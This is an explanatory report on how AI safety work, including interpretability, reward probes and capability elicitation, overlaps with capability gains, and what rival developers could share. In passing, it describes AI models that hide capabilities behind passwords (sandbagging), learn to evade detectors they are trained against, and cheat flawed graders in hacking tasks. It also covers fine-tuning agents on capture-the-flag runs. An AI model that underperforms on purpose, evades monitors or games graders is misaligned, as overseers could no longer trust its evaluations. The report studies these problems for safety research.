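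These diagnoses are useful to any developer, whether the fault is dangerous or only embarrassing. Before this work, Potts pointed out that OpenAI found and fixed GPT-4o's extreme sycophancy in 2025 without using interpretability, as far as the public knows. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* suggests that better tools might have traced the problem before release, though this has not been shown.

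Once researchers can link a fault to particular training examples, they can remove those examples. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, probes identified the data that had taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with certain harmful requests, and retraining without it significantly reduced the behaviour. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a companion to the study by Bhalla and colleagues, advertises gains in both safety and performance over the model before preference training. Ordinary preference training improved performance about as much but made the model less safe, so the method mostly reduced the alignment tax.

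There is less evidence that interpretability can help developers choose training data that makes a model more capable. Ai2, an institute that publishes its models in full, has described work by Matlin and Chakraborty that estimated which kinds of writing in Olmo 3's training corpus supported which abilities. A developer could use such estimates to buy or write more of the text that supports the abilities it wants. The commercial benefit would be large if this worked, but showing that it works requires another training run.

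### Steering behaviour

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. A researcher first finds a direction v that corresponds to a trait, often by subtracting the average activations without the trait from the average activations with it. The researcher then replaces an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Safety researchers use this to test whether a feature affects behaviour, and a product team could use it to adjust tone.

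The evidence is more about how models behave than how capable they are. Bhalla and colleagues made a model markedly more playful by rewarding answers that matched a direction for playfulness, though pushing hard slightly reduced benchmark accuracy. Steering during training was less reliable. When they steered the preferred answers towards refusal while the training data favoured compliance, the model partly learned to work around the steering, and the refusal direction lost some of its effect. Finding a feature for backtracking might one day help engineers improve reasoning, but there is little public evidence that steering helps a strong model solve harder problems.

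### Internal features as a training signal

The strongest recent evidence comes from using internal features in the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to make Google's Gemma-3-12B invent fewer facts. Checking every claim with a large model and web search is expensive, so they checked a sample of answers and trained probes to predict the verdicts. Two probes find factual claims and estimate whether each is invented. The model then has to maintain, retract or correct each suspect claim, and two more probes score the retraction or correction. The reward for reinforcement learning is that score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance.

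The finished system produced 58% fewer hallucinations. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the model inventing less and 13 from successful repairs. The other 35 came from leaving the corrections in the text as the model wrote, which made it more careful afterwards. The original model hallucinated roughly 31% less when the same probes prompted it to correct itself, so much of the benefit didn't need reinforcement learning. Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 with the large model and web search. Standard benchmark scores barely changed, although one broad test of knowledge fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The large model that supplied the training labels also judged the results, but the researchers checked a good deal by hand.

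Bhalla and colleagues made a simpler change to the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λs(x, y)

Here r is the ordinary reward, s measures how strongly the answer expresses an unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the correction. Reversing the sign encourages the concept instead. They tried this on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It was the only method they tested that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of the accuracy gained from preference training. It worked less well on narrow habits. Of the four they tried to suppress, including the flattery about physics, only the invented links decreased by a statistically reliable amount.

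Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a more ambitious plan to split each training update into labelled features and let the developer choose among them. For instance, training on arithmetic written in pirate slang teaches a model both the arithmetic and the slang, and the developer might keep only the arithmetic. Simply deleting the pirate-slang directions from the update fails because the model learns the slang another way.

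*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* repeats a common warning that training against a detector eventually teaches a model to evade it, so safety researchers could no longer rely on that detector. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, and found that the probes still worked on the trained one. The result is encouraging, but it covers one behaviour in one fairly small model, and the researchers accept that more training might change it. Goodfire also suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing.

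### The debate over publishing

Worries about H3 helped start a debate in 2023 over whether interpretability researchers should publish at all. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan laid out the debate in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*. They recommended showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely.

The argument for holding back interpretability research is that understanding a system makes it easier to improve. Hobbhahn and Chan thought it likely that a tool's value for capabilities would grow in proportion to its value for alignment, so the small spillovers so far might only show that the tools were still poor. One commenter on their post compared the theory of neural networks to quantum mechanics, which does not divide neatly into a branch for reactors and a branch for bombs. Capabilities researchers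 far outnumber alignment researchers and may have easier problems, so they may be quicker to use new findings. Nate Soares wanted a large community that shared results internally and promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

Those who favoured publishing replied that interpretability had produced almost no lasting gains in capability, and that secrecy would deprive a small field of recruits and criticism. Neel Nanda thought that research likely to do direct harm if published was mostly not worth doing, and that worrying about remote effects would keep people from acting. Others argued that tools improve when thousands of engineers use them. Stephen Casper noted that methods for making models more interpretable often made them less capable. But Cammarata has since found a case in which changes meant to help deep image networks learn also made their neurons much easier to understand.

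Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the prediction that the two uses would grow together. Fewer invented facts and better-targeted refusals are safety gains that customers also pay for. Goodfire is building its data tools into a commercial product, Silico. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's leaders talked to Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to explain security breaches that OpenAI's own AI had caused. So a high price does not prove that the buyer expected more capable models.

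The reply that spillovers have been small still holds for general ability, where published gains are modest or absent. But the published experiments mostly use open models far below the frontier. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know whether such techniques work on the private architectures of the leading developers, who have little reason to announce it if they do. Withholding papers also looks less useful than it did in 2023, because a company now sells the methods.

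### What joint work would reveal

A method reveals the least about the companies that develop it. Prasad and colleagues could describe theirs in full because they tested it on a model that anyone can download, and two rivals could do the same. Staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already co-written a paper at this level of generality, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Still, a shared method for reducing hallucinations would improve both companies' products.

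A trained tool reveals more about the model. A simple probe has one weight for each number in the activations it reads, so its size reveals the model's width. A labelled SAE is also a partial catalogue of what the model has learned, and features for a particular programming tool or benchmark would hint at its training data. A rival gets little practical use from either, though, because they work only on that model and its close relatives. Companies seldom have a good reason to exchange such tools unless they intend to release them openly.

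Findings about a named model are the most revealing. Ai2 explains that Goodfire could trace the loss of safety in Olmo to its source only because it had the preference data, the intermediate versions of the model, the training recipes and the evaluations. A frontier developer guards all of these. A competitor can learn how the company trains and what is in its data from even a one-line conclusion, such as that a model became less safe because the preferred answers in its training data accepted fictional excuses. Each company could instead run the shared method privately and report only whether it worked, but its partner would then have to take the result on trust.

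## Capability elicitation and evaluation tools

Most tests of dangerous abilities give a model a task and measure how far it gets, without looking inside the model as interpretability does. Such a test is only useful if the model does its best. A model that fails to break into a test network on a casual first try may succeed with a better prompt and more time, and a determined attacker would supply both. Evaluators therefore practise capability elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance to judge its risks. A team that wants to sell the same model as a programming assistant draws out its best performance in much the same way.

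### How evaluators find a model's best performance

METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives three reasons in its guidelines for trying to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. Somebody may steal or download the model and retrain it. Users of a widely sold model will together try far more prompts and tools than any tester. And a developer might adjust a model to fail a particular test while keeping most of its abilities, which is harder to get away with if the evaluator is trying to bring them out. The guidelines aim for a score that reflects what people could plausibly get from the model with moderate further work.

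The cheapest method is prompting, such as adding a few solved examples or asking the model to reason step by step. Evaluators also give the model tools, such as a command line and a web browser, and a scaffold, which is the software that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. They may fine-tune the model on examples of the task. They can also let it try many times. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

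pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. That is good enough for a hacker, who can usually tell when an attack has worked. A customer who gets 20 different answers to a legal question can't tell which is right, so a product also needs a way to choose among them.

METR recommends practising on one set of tasks and then scoring the model on another. Between practice runs, the evaluator reads and sorts the failures. Some are "spurious", such as when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of time. Evaluators should fix all of these, even during the final test. "Real" failures, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept, have no obvious remedy, so evaluators should try to reduce them during practice and then leave whatever remains. Some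 fixes help with one kind of task but cause trouble on another. METR had not tested whether failures divide this way and described its advice as informed guesses.

Product teams do nearly all of this work too. The clearest exception is the treatment of refusals. METR counts an ethical refusal as a spurious failure because a little fine-tuning would probably remove it, whereas a company selling the model usually wants it to keep refusing.

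An evaluator's scaffold can apparently also be a close substitute for a commercial one. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared METR's own scaffolds with the programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. With Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, neither commercial agent seemed to do better at completing long tasks. But one of METR's scaffolds is very simple, so a rival would gain little by obtaining it.

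### Latent and added capability

A participant in a forum discussion, *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, argued that evaluators either miss important capabilities and wrongly reassure people, or do "public competitive elicitation & amplification work". If that is right, rivals who work together to improve their elicitation methods are also jointly improving their products.

One can distinguish elicitation, which reveals what a model can already do, from enhancement, which adds something new. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers an informal definition along these lines, in which a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform the task well, even if nobody has found that prompt. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself, so it may ask the model to translate like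 a professional but may not include a French-English dictionary. A capability is latent if such a prompt exists but nobody has found it, and added if no such prompt would have worked before the model received new training or tools.

Training makes the distinction harder to apply. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, start from the result of reinforcement learning with the KL penalty used in RLHF. At its optimum, the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

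π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

π₀ and β mean the same as in the RLHF formula, R is the reward before the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^10, or about 22,000. This raises a success rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 96%, although the training has only made existing answers more likely. If the model was right only once in a trillion attempts, it would still almost always be wrong after training.

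Li and Liu call the first kind of change elicitation, and reserve "creation" for training that brings new behaviour within practical reach. The qualifier "practical" is necessary because a language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability. Whether a behaviour counts as latent therefore depends on how many attempts someone is willing to make.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to observe the difference by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, giving each up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals caught up and usually overtook them as attempts increased. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with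 128 attempts each. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to 25 very hard problems and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, did extend what the model could solve.

The result depends on the training method. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, then added a teacher's worked solutions to a few of them before starting reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher supplied outside information, so the gain fits Yue and colleagues'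 findings about distillation.

Counting successes over many attempts can therefore separate latent capability from added capability for a given model, task and budget. But a problem that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts will usually look unsolvable to an evaluator who stops at 256. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a more formal way to distinguish teaching from elicitation, but develops it with toy models.

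Even a perfect test for elicitation would not give a competition lawyer the line between safety and capabilities collaboration. Under Li and Liu's definition, improving a model from being right once in 1,000 attempts to 96% of the time is entirely elicitation, yet customers would pay a good deal for that improvement because they usually ask a question only once.

### Models with hidden capabilities

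Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by hiding a capability themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models that performed well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning without the password.

On programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. A multiple-choice knowledge test needed a few hundred, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Demonstrations from one subject often recovered performance in others. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only mark answers right or wrong, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the programming ability. It worked less well for mathematics, because the locked model imitated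 a model so bad at mathematics that it gave few correct answers to reward.

In these experiments, the researchers knew the models had the hidden ability because they had put it there. When an ordinary model improves after fine-tuning, there is no locked original for comparison, so the examples may have uncovered an existing ability or taught a new one. The researchers had also trained their models to be good at the hidden tasks, which probably made the ability easier to recover. In small models that they locked from the beginning of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data. The experiments cover only abilities that some prompt could reveal, so they do not measure what tools or a large fine-tuning run might add.

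Later researchers have tried to make the test harder. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that success on an easily unlocked model mostly shows that the lock was weak. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a model whose internal states and answers both change when the password is missing. Supplying the opening of this model's answer recovers only part of the hidden ability.

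### How much difference elicitation makes

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed such gains as equivalent training compute. If a model trained with compute C performs, after an improvement, as well as an unimproved model trained with C′, the gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

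Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. But a gain on one test may not carry over to others. InstructGPT's training improved instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would, but it didn't improve results on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on other people's published results and did not have much confidence in any single estimate.

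Those figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. More recent evidence comes largely from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has varied how many tokens a model may use on a task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost only about $10. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a larger effect for the best models. With 2.5 million tokens, they could complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours, at an 80% success rate, and raising the limit to 50 million tokens extended this to tasks that take about 14 hours.

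The effect is smaller in some other fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual and let them submit up to 999 answers. The table shows average gains in percentage points, except for HealthBench's gain from the larger budget, which is in benchmark points. The gains in the two columns overlap, so they should not be added together.

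| Benchmark | Larger token budget | Repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The second column scores each model on its best submission, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. Models often did this on HealthBench, so a doctor using one would see less of the benefit.

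McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple, published methods, and any customer with enough money can let a model run longer. Two rivals that shared this part of their elicitation work would therefore reveal very little. Their private fine-tuning data and evaluation tasks would be worth more.

### How an evaluation becomes a training environment

An evaluation task with an automatic grader can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. A simpler way to train on the task is to fine-tune the model on successful runs.

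In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Safety evaluators use such exercises to measure hacking ability. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, took 658 exercises from a public teaching archive and built software that sets each one up automatically. Two openly available models attempted the exercises, sometimes with hints from solutions written by human players. An attempt succeeded if it produced the right flag.

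The researchers kept 486 successful runs and used them to fine-tune other models. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, raised its average score across three separate hacking benchmarks from 22.0% to 31.9%. On the benchmark drawn from professional competitions, its score rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. The researchers collected the training runs with a scaffold that had been built for evaluation, and used it again to test the fine-tuned models.

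A rival given the tasks and grader would save a lot of work. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) describes a way to train hacking agents on invented runs, without access to the original exercises. Zhuo and colleagues report that its 32-billion-parameter model averaged 33.4%, slightly better than their own model, but needed 9,464 training runs, compared with 486 for theirs. Withholding the tasks would therefore slow a competent rival but not stop it.

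Because the grader supplies the reward, its faults can carry over to the model. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that a grader that checks only the flag gives full credit however the model found it. Two companies that trained on the same flawed grader could both teach their models to cheat. Passing a test may also overstate a model's value to customers. METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a well-known programming benchmark.

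Scores are most useful to a rival when they are detailed. Cai and colleagues used results on individual problems to decide what to train on next, because a model learns little from problems it always solves or always fails. A partner that tests a company's model and returns task-by-task results has already done much of the work of choosing those problems. Full transcripts would be even more useful, since they can be used directly for distillation. Zhuo and colleagues avoided using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to produce their training runs because that use is restricted.

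Safety researchers have their own reason to forbid training on shared tasks. METR warns against it in its guidelines because a model that has learned the solutions may score highly from memory. A ban would protect both the evaluation and competition between the companies, although a company could still build and train on similar tasks.

### Possible dividing lines

If two rivals evaluate each other's models but keep their elicitation methods private, they protect their fine-tuning data and scaffolding. But when a model gets a low score, its developer can't tell whether the model is weak or the evaluator did a poor job. Independent evaluators face this problem too. METR relied partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The rivals could disclose only the token budget and the number of attempts, which AISI already wants evaluators to report. That would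 probably work for hacking tests, where scores depend heavily on the token budget, but it would not reveal whether an evaluator had done too little fine-tuning.

Reporting only pass or fail would reveal less than the detailed results that OpenAI and Anthropic published about each other's models in 2025. A single verdict on a whole suite gives a rival almost nothing to train on, though for an unreleased model it may still reveal roughly how advanced the model is. A single verdict is also poor safety information. AISI objects to reducing capability to one score or a pass. Its example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million.

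Pass/fail results for each task can be enough to improve a model's performance. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, repeated submissions added 9.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the model received no feedback, and 25.2 when it learned only whether each answer was correct. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered hidden programming ability with the same kind of signal. A pass/fail rule would therefore need to apply to the suite as a whole and keep task-by-task results from the developer's training team.

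A cap on fine-tuning would be hard to set, although it looks more objective because lawyers could write a number into the agreement. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples to recover knowledge that was already in their model, and Zhuo and colleagues used 486 to substantially improve their model's hacking ability. A cap low enough to prevent that kind of improvement would also block some of the fine-tuning needed to recover existing knowledge, so evaluators might declare a dangerous model safe. Limiting compute would be no better, because the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues surveyed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The companies could instead allow as much fine-tuning as the evaluation needs and require the evaluator to delete the improved model afterwards, but the evaluator's engineers would still remember which examples worked.

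## Whether capability uses can be measured or foreseen

Rival developers would need fewer limits on sharing and fine-tuning if they could tell in advance which safety projects will also improve their products. A lawyer who must approve a joint project could check how closely safety scores follow capabilities in existing models, or ask experts in the field for a forecast. These correlations are useful for identifying safety tests that mostly measure capability, but much less useful for judging techniques. The forecasts on record were often right that a technique would be useful, but vague about how it would be used.

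### Correlating safety scores with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combined them into one capability score per model:

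C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's result on one test, measured in standard deviations above or below the average model. The weights w come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination on which the models differ most. The resulting score captured about 71% of the variation in the test scores. Meta's Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

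The researchers then ranked the models on each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and compared that ranking with the capability ranking. They used Spearman's correlation, which for rankings without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models come 1st to 5th on capability and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. The value of ρ ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability about as strongly looks much like another capability test. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.4 as low.

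| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena) | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Hard questions used in research on supervising stronger AI (GPQA, QuALITY) | 0.78, 0.89 |
| Social bias (three benchmarks) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (three kinds) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
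| Ethical behaviour in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not flattering the user | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability, so a developer could raise its score on many of them by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench reward much the same thing as RLHF. More capable models knew more about ethics but also flattered users more, so ethical knowledge and ethical behavior need to be measured separately.

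Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that designers look for safety properties that don't improve automatically as models get better. They also wanted developers to claim progress on safety only when safety had improved more than capability. They doubted that researchers would keep to the milder rule of comparing safety methods on one fixed model, because such rules tend to be dropped once a benchmark becomes popular.

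### Why techniques are harder to judge than benchmarks

These correlations compare finished models, so they don't show what a technique does to any one model. In the study, for example, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96 across chat models. The Brier score is a common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. It is the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the right answers, so it depends on accuracy as well as calibration. But when researchers compare two calibration techniques on the same model, the score may isolate the improvement in calibration quite well. A lawyer who saw only the 0.96 correlation might wrongly conclude that a technique for improving Brier scores was capabilities work.

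Developers can test for capability effects directly by training the same model with and without the technique and comparing scores on capability tests, as Huang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues did for safety training. This requires a working technique, which a project usually doesn't have when the lawyer has to decide whether to approve the project. The partners could run an early pilot on a small open model, but the effect on a large model might be the opposite. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF can lower a small model's test scores and raise a large one's.

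A technique that has a low correlation with the capability score can still have commercial value. The score comes from examinations in subjects such as medicine and mathematics, so a method that reduced needless refusals could win customers without changing the score.

### Later studies

Two studies from 2026 partly support *Safetywashing* and show how much such results depend on the choice of test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models across pairs of 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks carrying the same label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative, so the more capable models did worse. The findings held in separate analyses of models released before and after October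 2024.

Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and benchmarks for the two kinds of refusal measured clearly separate things. Test format also mattered. Benchmarks graded by another language model resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did. A project's correlation with capability might therefore partly reflect how its organisers chose to grade the answers.

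Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias. Ren and colleagues had warned in 2024 that developers were presenting one part of BBQ as a safety result although it mostly measured capability. Developers still often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a commercial model.

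*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines safety tests for agents, which are models that act through software tools. One test, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of agents' actions and decide which were unsafe. Across 20 models, R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when safe and unsafe records counted equally. The correlation was only 0.16 when the score was the share of safe records that the model correctly cleared. When the researchers had tested only nine models, this second correlation was 0.85. That early result was badly misleading, and it changed only because they tested more models, since the benchmark and the original nine models stayed the same.

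The developer seems to matter too. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar scores on knowledge tests differed in safety by company. Among models from the same company, the more capable ones were sometimes safer and sometimes less safe. The finding is tentative because the study included only a few models from each company, but it suggests that an industry-wide correlation may not reliably predict what a technique will do for two particular partners.

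### What the inventors wrote at the time

Papers written before a technique was widely used show what researchers expected of it. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues wrote that training on goals nobody can specify precisely "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly", and they called RLHF a step towards practical applications. They calculated that 5,000 human comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours and cost roughly $36 at the American minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. A careful reader could have seen that the method was affordable and widely applicable. But the tasks they discussed involved games and robots, which gave readers no reason to expect a chatbot with millions of users five years later.

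Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, made similar claims for another safety method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They proposed training two copies of a model to argue about a question while a human judges which copy gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that a person could supervise a system that knew far more than the person did. In their one experiment, the judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

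The debate paper opens with the aim of making AI "broadly useful for challenging real-world tasks", and its examples include choosing a holiday and deciding whether to interview a job applicant. Irving and colleagues also wanted safe methods to compete with unsafe ones, which amounts to hoping for commercial use. Yet debate has had no publicly known success comparable to ChatGPT. Much the same people had expected both methods to be useful, so a lawyer could not have predicted from their optimism alone which one would transform the industry.

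Researchers could already measure the capability gain from process supervision, which rewards a model for each correct reasoning step. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) called the gain in mathematics a "negative alignment tax", expected it to encourage adoption of the method, and said it was unknown whether the gain would extend to other subjects. Seven months later, Davidson and colleagues listed the method among ways to improve a model's capabilities after its main training, and put the gain at about 8%. However, the gain measured in 2023 didn't settle which method developers would use later. Two years on, DeepSeek's R1 learned largely from checks on final answers.

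Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which introduced AI feedback, discussed a different kind of second use. It said that its methods "have a dual use" because they make it easier to train models that behave as their creators intend, including creators with bad intentions. It also warned that developers who needed less human feedback might release models that people had barely tested. The methods have a commercial use for the same reason, since a company selling an assistant also wants it to behave as intended, but the warning did not state this.

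In all four cases, the researchers described a broad use in advance or gave the reader enough to infer one. They did not foresee, or at least did not write down in these passages, the particular product, how soon it would arrive or the size of the market. These four cases also make foresight look easier than it was, because they are among the best-known safety methods. Dozens of forgotten proposals probably had equally hopeful introductions.

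### A fair test of foresight

A fair test of whether people can foresee capability uses would start with a fixed list, such as every technique that certain safety teams published between 2016 and 2022, including forgotten ones. The testers would then collect judgements about each technique written before the outcome was known, from grant applications, impact statements or forum arguments. New forecasts about old techniques would be nearly worthless because today's experts know what happened to RLHF. The testers would also need to define spillover in advance. They might count a technique if a developer reported using it in a commercial model within three years, or if it improved general test scores at the same training cost.

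Forecasts need careful scoring because most techniques probably never reach a product. Suppose 10 out of 100 do. A forecaster who always says "no" is right 90% of the time but misses every case a competition lawyer would worry about. A second forecaster who flags 30 techniques and catches 8 of the 10 is right only 76% of the time but is far more useful. Always saying "yes" can also score well under the wrong rule. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program answering "unsafe" to everything in R-Judge would beat five of 21 real models on the benchmark's main measure.

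The test should also include capability papers from the same years. If 12 of 100 capability techniques reached products and 10 of 100 safety techniques did, a lawyer could infer almost nothing about commercial use from the label "safety". If the figures were 40 and 10, the label would be a helpful though imperfect guide.

Ren and colleagues concluded that intuitive arguments predict correlations poorly. They wrote out plausible arguments for and against several research areas and then measured the benchmarks, but they did not ask anyone to record a forecast first. Their results show that people can make a clever argument on either side of most questions, but not how often an experienced researcher would have guessed right. The results also concern benchmarks rather than techniques.

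### What experts think

Alignment researchers are fairly relaxed about the chance that their work also advances capabilities. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that about 125 of them generally disagreed with the statements that alignment research with some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done, and that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. The respondents also wrongly expected their colleagues to see the two kinds of work as incompatible.

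Berg and colleagues suggest that the respondents think capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment research adds little. That may be right, but the survey didn't ask respondents for their reasons. A researcher could expect a large spillover and still think the work worth doing, so the answers are better evidence of what researchers will tolerate than of what they can predict. Almost all the respondents came through a post on LessWrong. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, two fields where developers have since found commercial uses for safety tools.

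Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give more specific advice, although their rivals are states such as the United States and China. They ask whether joint work would advance AI generally, help one rival catch up, expose secrets or create openings for sabotage. On those grounds they judge two areas less risky than the others:

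- **Verification**, which means checking claims about a system, such as how much computing power a training run used. Confirming a known fact seldom makes a model better.
- **Protocols**, which put existing good practice into writing, for example in a common definition of an AI incident.

Bucknall and colleagues consider shared infrastructure and evaluations harder cases. General research software and computers can serve any purpose, though so much already exists that a little more may not matter. Evaluations rarely improve a model directly, but the methods used to draw out its best performance can. They give the example of "think step by step", which began as a prompt that improved test results and now appears in the standing instructions of some reasoning models. They do not rule out cooperation in either area, and they think that work on the basic science of evaluation, or on tests for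 false and biased content, would reveal much less than tests of hacking ability.

Their ranking is based on argument rather than measurement, and it needs adjusting for companies. Protocols score well because they reveal little technology. But a protocol that defines when a model is too dangerous to release, and what its developer must do then, may commit competitors to holding back products. This could make protocols the most sensitive of the four areas for antitrust. Verification raises a smaller problem of the same kind, because rivals would like to know how much computing a company has used on an unreleased model.

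### What a lawyer could know at approval

Before work begins, a lawyer can ask the engineers whether the project will change how models are trained or only check facts about them, and whether anyone has tried the method on an open model and compared it with ordinary training. The lawyer can also read the proposal, which may promise more useful or reliable models. If a method trains models towards something that users like, it is sensible to assume it will have commercial uses, even if nobody can name one yet. In 2017, a lawyer could have learned from RLHF's inventors that they saw practical applications for it, but could only have guessed that it would lead to ChatGPT.

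So reviewers approving a project can reasonably say whether a spillover is likely and why, but they can't reliably estimate its size or name the product it would affect. A claim that a project has no capability use would need much stronger evidence, especially if the project involves training.

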